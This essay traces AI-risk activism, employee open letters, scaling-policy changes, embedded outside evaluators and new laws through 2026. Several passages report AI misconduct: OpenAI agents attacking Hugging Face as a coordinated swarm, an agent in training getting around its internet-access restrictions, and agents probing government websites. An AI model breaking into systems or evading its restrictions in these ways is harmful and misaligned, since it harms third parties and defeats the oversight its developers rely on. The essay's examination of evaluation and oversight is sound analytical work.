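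ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to ban superintelligence but not other AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Miotti, argued that slowing progress towards superintelligence would "do nothing" about the threat of extinction. He was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had just called for developers to pace themselves. Miotti was right that slower development has the same result if nobody uses the extra time, but a campaign for a ban also needs time. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the bills in Britain and the United States to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

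The word "superintelligence" has meanwhile become harder for campaigners to use, because American officials may now read a demand to ban superintelligence as a demand to ban AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, and he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

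PauseAI wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. It has groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprinted news report from the autumn of 2026. Weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These figures come from PauseAI, and many of the people who signed up may do little more. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports just over 300 people at a march in February and hundreds at another in November.

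MIRI and PauseAI both value candour but apply it differently. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* forbids "tactical self-censorship", on the grounds that if every group holds back to protect its credibility, nobody will be left to tell the truth. But it also tells volunteers to emphasise uncertainty and never to claim that AI will definitely take over. This message is easier to defend than MIRI's and leaves room for people with very different estimates of the risk.

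Pull The Plug, a British group founded in January 2026, has about 300 members and uses direct action, such as unfurling a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Its *About Us* describes the group as non-violent and not opposed to AI. Its main demand is for citizens' assemblies with the power to make binding decisions about the technology. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, called disruptive tactics "extremely counterproductive" because companies could portray the whole movement as criminal. In April 2026, one opponent of AI had already thrown a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and another had fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home over plans for data centres.

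Some people still try to influence developers from inside, by working on their safety teams or advising them, while others now urge the public to act. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours told readers to discuss their fears candidly with friends, family and colleagues. It argued that most voters already want more caution but don't yet consider the subject very important, and that politicians will act once voters do. The charity welcomed the "huge cascading shift" in opinion that had followed as more people spoke up, though mistaken views can spread the same way.

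Funding is uneven across the campaigns. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in February 2026, while Pull The Plug depends on an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. In November, Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and needed money within weeks. The article is more an informed appeal than an independent audit, because Vael Gates had founded such a group and the organisations surveyed mostly described themselves.

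### Alliances with critics of present harms

When Gebru and Bender's group rejected the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Three years later, many organisations were acting on that view. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several Christian groups, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Signatories of *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asked their representatives to pass the Sanders bill. In November a consumer group, a children's safety group and two other organisations asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that their complaint quotes industry warnings about the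 death of every human being. One of the groups added that chatbots had pushed children towards suicide.

Members of these alliances apply pressure together for different reasons, so the alliances bring in people whom arguments about extinction would never have reached. The head of PauseAI's British branch found that people outside a London tube station mostly worried about children's thinking skills and careless office work. A Scottish conservation charity that opposed data centres grew its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000.

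The partners could also split easily. A company could satisfy a conservation charity by moving a data centre, or a union by guaranteeing jobs, and then train the same model. People who fear extinction would have gained at most some delay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose more than 50 members are trying to prevent such splits by coordinating policy and testing messages together. whpearson proposed something similar in 2017, but almost nobody was interested.

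### Evidence on unity and radical groups

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing a united movement against AI risk with a divided one, but researchers have tested several common assumptions about unity. The organisers of joint statements assume that visible agreement among experts persuades people. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. On average, this raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their own beliefs by only about a tenth of one. The effect on beliefs about AI may be smaller still, because experts disagree about extinction. Joint statements show that many experts are worried, but critics can also gather signatures.

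Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many critics had argued. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they saw. This removes one reason for the two camps to avoid each other, but it does not show that legislators can attend to both, since they have limited time for new laws.

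Research on radical groups partly contradicts Fournes. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They described a moderate group the same way to everyone but varied what a more radical group in the same movement did or wanted. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates then looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

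A real protest produced a similar but small result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so something else that month may have contributed to the rise.

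Such tactics usually reduce public support for the radicals themselves. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters behaved more extremely. Violence seems to be worse for both radicals and moderates. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow governments or win independence. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not help these campaigns, and fewer people joined the campaigns when such groups were active.

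One of Leahy and Gabe's readers had defended them by arguing that their extreme position would make moderates look reasonable. The experiments provide little support for this, because Leahy and MIRI make radical demands but use conventional tactics. Pull The Plug does the reverse, so its stunts might help PauseAI if the public can tell the two groups apart. That would be harder than it was with Friends of the Earth, which people had known for decades, because most people first heard of these campaigns in 2026. The studies of protest also measured sympathy among the general public, but much of the community's influence still depends on a few executives and officials, who may react very differently when someone attacks one of their homes.

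## 2023–2026: pressure on developers from employees, evaluators and the law

Executives cannot build AI without researchers, though they can keep working while outsiders protest. In 2012, a LessWrong member proposed that programmers refuse to work on risky AGI projects. AI researchers soon had some of the bargaining power this plan required, and from 2023 they sometimes used it. Outside evaluators, legislators and a prosecutor also put pressure on developers. Developers changed course several times, but often just after an accident of their own, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved.

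### Why AI workers have bargaining power

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and asked why some had worked. He defined bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side for refusing to agree, while withstanding one's own. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that employers struggled to replace them, though estimates of how many people had the skills ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. In 2018, Google's staff opposed its Pentagon drone contract. In a smaller action that year, fifty researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

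Belfield also saw weaknesses in the employees' position. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. Universities were training more specialists, and companies might need fewer of them as work shifted from research to routine products. He did not discuss whether AI itself might replace the researchers. By June 2026, AI models produced most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a model can do a departing engineer's work, the company loses little when she resigns, so employees who fear self-improving AI may have less leverage as the danger grows.

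OpenAI's staff used this leverage most forcefully in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he was back within days. They risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and many owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Their threat was close to the mass resignation that the LessWrong member had imagined, but they used it to defeat the board, the only body with the authority to stop the company.

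By May 2024 eight people known for their concern about safety had left OpenAI. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, then revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat within about a week. Publicity is the obvious explanation, since the terms had been in use for years. That June, current and former employees asked AI companies to allow open criticism and set up anonymous channels for reporting danger, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. OpenAI widened its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, after an outside group, AIWI, had sent it a detailed critique. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among the leading developers, though AIWI was partly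 judging its own success.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, later counted 1,386. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of all the leading developers, which implies a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

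The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a demand to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it more carefully as a request for the means to slow AI if that became necessary. The letter was thus closer to MIRI's proposed off-switch than to the 2023 pause letter.

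Employees usually write open letters to press their employers into something the employers would rather not do, but executives also signed this one. Amodei signed, and Willison (2026) noted the names of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and of Sutskever, who by then ran his own company. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help the government prepare. The signatories had a good reason to address the government, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But nobody threatened to resign, and executives could endorse the whole letter without giving anything up.

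Earlier that year, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies had signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take on work that Anthropic had refused.

Amodei borrowed a phrase from the letter "Pacing the Frontier" for the title of an essay in September. The letter probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, because they could see that many of their own researchers would welcome it. There is no public evidence that the letter changed a particular decision about training. Also in September, the United States agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which lets one government warn the other but is not a tool for slowing development.

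Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. A tribute that Mowshowitz quoted credited them with central roles in the letter, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and efforts to keep AI reasoning readable by humans. The three said publicly that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation, but the company has not published evidence that would settle which account is right.

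Korbak had recently written that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was very glad to be allowed to say so. Even if OpenAI had a sound reason to dismiss him, colleagues who don't know that reason may decide to say less. California's AI safety law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not those who take confidential information to an outside research group.

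### Promises to pause and promises to slow down

Anthropic, which had built its reputation partly on promises, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first of the scaling policies that Leahy and Gabe attacked that autumn. The policy ranked AI systems by danger, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before the company reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under third-level protections without having published the full definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 version was outdated and that the company had revised its approach in October 2024.

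In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise of its scaling policy, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Commercial interest would have led to the same decision, so the decision alone does not show which motive Anthropic had. If Anthropic was sincere, it should accept a pause that binds its rivals equally. Whatever the motive, critics of scaling policies were right that a company could withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business.

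Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. But he argued that with the models of 2026, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

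His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wanted developers to take more time over safety while continuing to train models throughout.

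Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same for evaluators, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first fear, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

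On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to strengthen their internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still influence a company that feared the embarrassment of breaking a promise to the president, but only if outsiders could discover the breach.

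### What evaluators may see and publish

The companies and the evaluators spent the autumn negotiating over who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings without the company editing them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were, as of 5 October, still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports.

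On 15 October Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could challenge in public. Other evaluators got less generous terms. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needed permission to publish.

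METR finished one review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments changed none of the conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a company may never need to use its veto if reviewers leave out what they expect it to reject.

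Reuters first reported the dispute in the week of Anthropic's announcement, but one of its sources said the talks had already shifted by 8 October. The article therefore cannot have caused the shift, though reporters' questions might have. METR also had the kind of bargaining power Belfield described. Few organisations could do the work, Amodei had named METR as an example in his essay, and an announcement without METR would have looked weak.

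OpenAI's terms came a month later and were narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a few Transluce staff, each approved by OpenAI, may work at the company for six weeks from early December. They may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the staff may not publish results about internal-only models, the unreleased systems that worry Amodei. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

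The other assessors face limits too. Apollo will stay for four months, but can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standard for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

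Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord instead of Altman's stronger pledge. The accord may have been an easier promise for OpenAI to keep. Mowshowitz suspected a retreat, though he hoped the pilot would lead to something better.

The evaluators of 2026 can only report, unlike the inspectors in Hibbard's draft law of 2003. Their reports may still be valuable, because campaigners, investors and legislators otherwise depend on what companies choose to disclose. A full assessment takes more time than outsiders have usually had. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*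 (2026), they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had reported this limitation themselves.

### What the law adds

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By December the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is very little time to investigate a company and defend a decision in court. Illinois will not require annual independent audits until 2028, and if Amodei's fear about a swarm is correct, the danger he described could arrive before the first one.

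Companies had already adapted their paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, among others, so the cause is unusually clear. But the framework also describes processes that OpenAI already had, so the law may not have changed how anyone worked. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to compare OpenAI's procedures before and after the law, or find a case where its staff delayed a model because the law required it.

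Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California alongside its own scaling policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that a company may prepare one document for the law and another that it follows. He could not see how to write a rule about risk reports that a determined company could not game. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to safety rules in 2001. A more innocent reason for having two documents is that a company may promise more in a voluntary policy than it would dare to in a legal one, where a missed target could bring a penalty.

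In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI announced its assessors at about the same time. ITPro wrote that OpenAI had admitted political pressure forced it to act, but in the passage ITPro quoted, OpenAI says only that the assessments also support its commitments under the accord. Altman had promised evaluators two months before the suit, so the suit cannot have prompted the promise, though it may have affected when OpenAI acted on it.

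### What made OpenAI pause

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

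On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Some reports linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By November it had arranged for METR to assess its largest reinforcement-learning run.

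The incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's two pauses. Both came soon after incidents, and the company paused the activity that had gone wrong, which a general argument for slowing AI would not explain. Public campaigners had been demanding a pause since 2023 without getting one from OpenAI. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared only after the July attack, and its signatories did not ask any company to stop.

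Commercial interest could also explain the response to these incidents. A company whose software breaks into other companies may face lawsuits and lose customers, so even an owner who cared nothing about extinction would have reason to stop and repair it, just as manufacturers stop production lines. Internal messages could help show which motives mattered. Commercial interest would look more important if managers mostly discussed liability, customers and the coming sale of shares. Staff pressure or the community's arguments would deserve more credit if researchers had refused to continue, or if managers had worried about losing control of a stronger model. Musk's lawsuit made the founders' emails public, and California's lawsuit may do the same for messages about these decisions.

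Comparing companies would also help, because employees of Google and Meta signed the same letter as employees of OpenAI. If companies with no serious incident of their own slowed down as much as those that had one, that would be evidence that the letter had an effect, whereas a slowdown only at companies with incidents would be evidence against this. The effect of a law would look different, because companies should change their behaviour where the law applies, or close to the date it takes effect, even in a month without incidents.

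Advocacy probably influenced how companies responded to incidents more than when they responded. METR and Redwood already existed when OpenAI needed outside investigators, and a company in that position can only call in experts who have already spent years learning the work. Amodei cited METR's findings when he proposed embedded evaluators, though he also took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks.

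Amodei attributed his own change of mind to the attack and the speed of AI progress, but other pressures may also have contributed. His essay appeared the week Jacob Coxon resigned, while a growing number of American lawmakers were calling for new rules and his company was preparing to go public. Dated drafts would show whether he had decided before Coxon resigned, but not how far two decades of argument about self-improving AI had influenced either man.

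### Whether a slowdown serves the companies

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share sale, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can impress investors. A leading company may also gain from a general slowdown, which preserves its lead, and from safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's views on other policies fit the suspicion of self-interest. It had declined to sign an industry letter in favour of openly released models, and Amodei called for a crackdown on companies that copy the abilities of other developers' models. He said that Anthropic had never wanted to ban open models, but both positions benefit a company that sells access to closed ones.

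Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit, mainly by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on self-improving AI. He opposed using a federal law to block most stricter state laws and wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only protection from regulation would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The limits on speed could still favour companies already in front.

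Self-interested and sincerely worried companies often make the same public statements, so outsiders learn more from acts that a self-interested company is less likely to take. To use invented figures, suppose that after the July attack a company concerned only with its share price would promise to admit evaluators 80% of the time, and a sincerely worried company 90%. The promise would multiply the odds that the company is sincere by only 1.125. If the first kind of company would go on to grant real access 20% of the time and the second 60%, granting it would triple the odds. By this standard, Anthropic's agreement with METR is better evidence of sincerity than its essay, and OpenAI's pilot is weaker evidence than full access would have been. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge is evidence against its sincerity.

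Amodei also described a way to use commercial competition to promote safety. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The tactic relies on the scarcity of talent that Belfield described, but doesn't require a strike or a petition. Mowshowitz liked the idea but noted that candidates may praise whatever practices they think Anthropic wants praised, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

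The method works best for a company at the front of the field, and Amodei admitted that holding that position also speeds up the whole field. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed developers could build it safely. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Christiano had answered much the same question in 2023. Legislators would learn from Amodei's answer whether he opposes any pause or only pausing alone.

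### Whether insiders stay independent

Employees and evaluators learn things that outsiders cannot, but the company controls their access and its employees' pay. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which summarizes reporting by Wired, says that the economist Tom Cunningham left after complaining that OpenAI's economic research team was becoming its propaganda arm. OpenAI's strategy chief then told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself responsible for putting AI into the world. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but an economist who finds that AI destroys jobs may have no solution to offer, and the public would still want to know about the finding.

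Evaluators have tried to protect their independence by limiting what they accept from AI companies. METR takes no money from them and relies on donations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, the one accountants face when they depend on fees from the firms they audit, but evaluators still need companies to invite them back. They might lose the access their work requires if they write a harsh report, which is why some critics want governments to choose the auditors.

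An evaluator that refuses restricted access keeps its independence but learns much less. Transluce accepted the restrictions and has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so this account will not appear until 2027.
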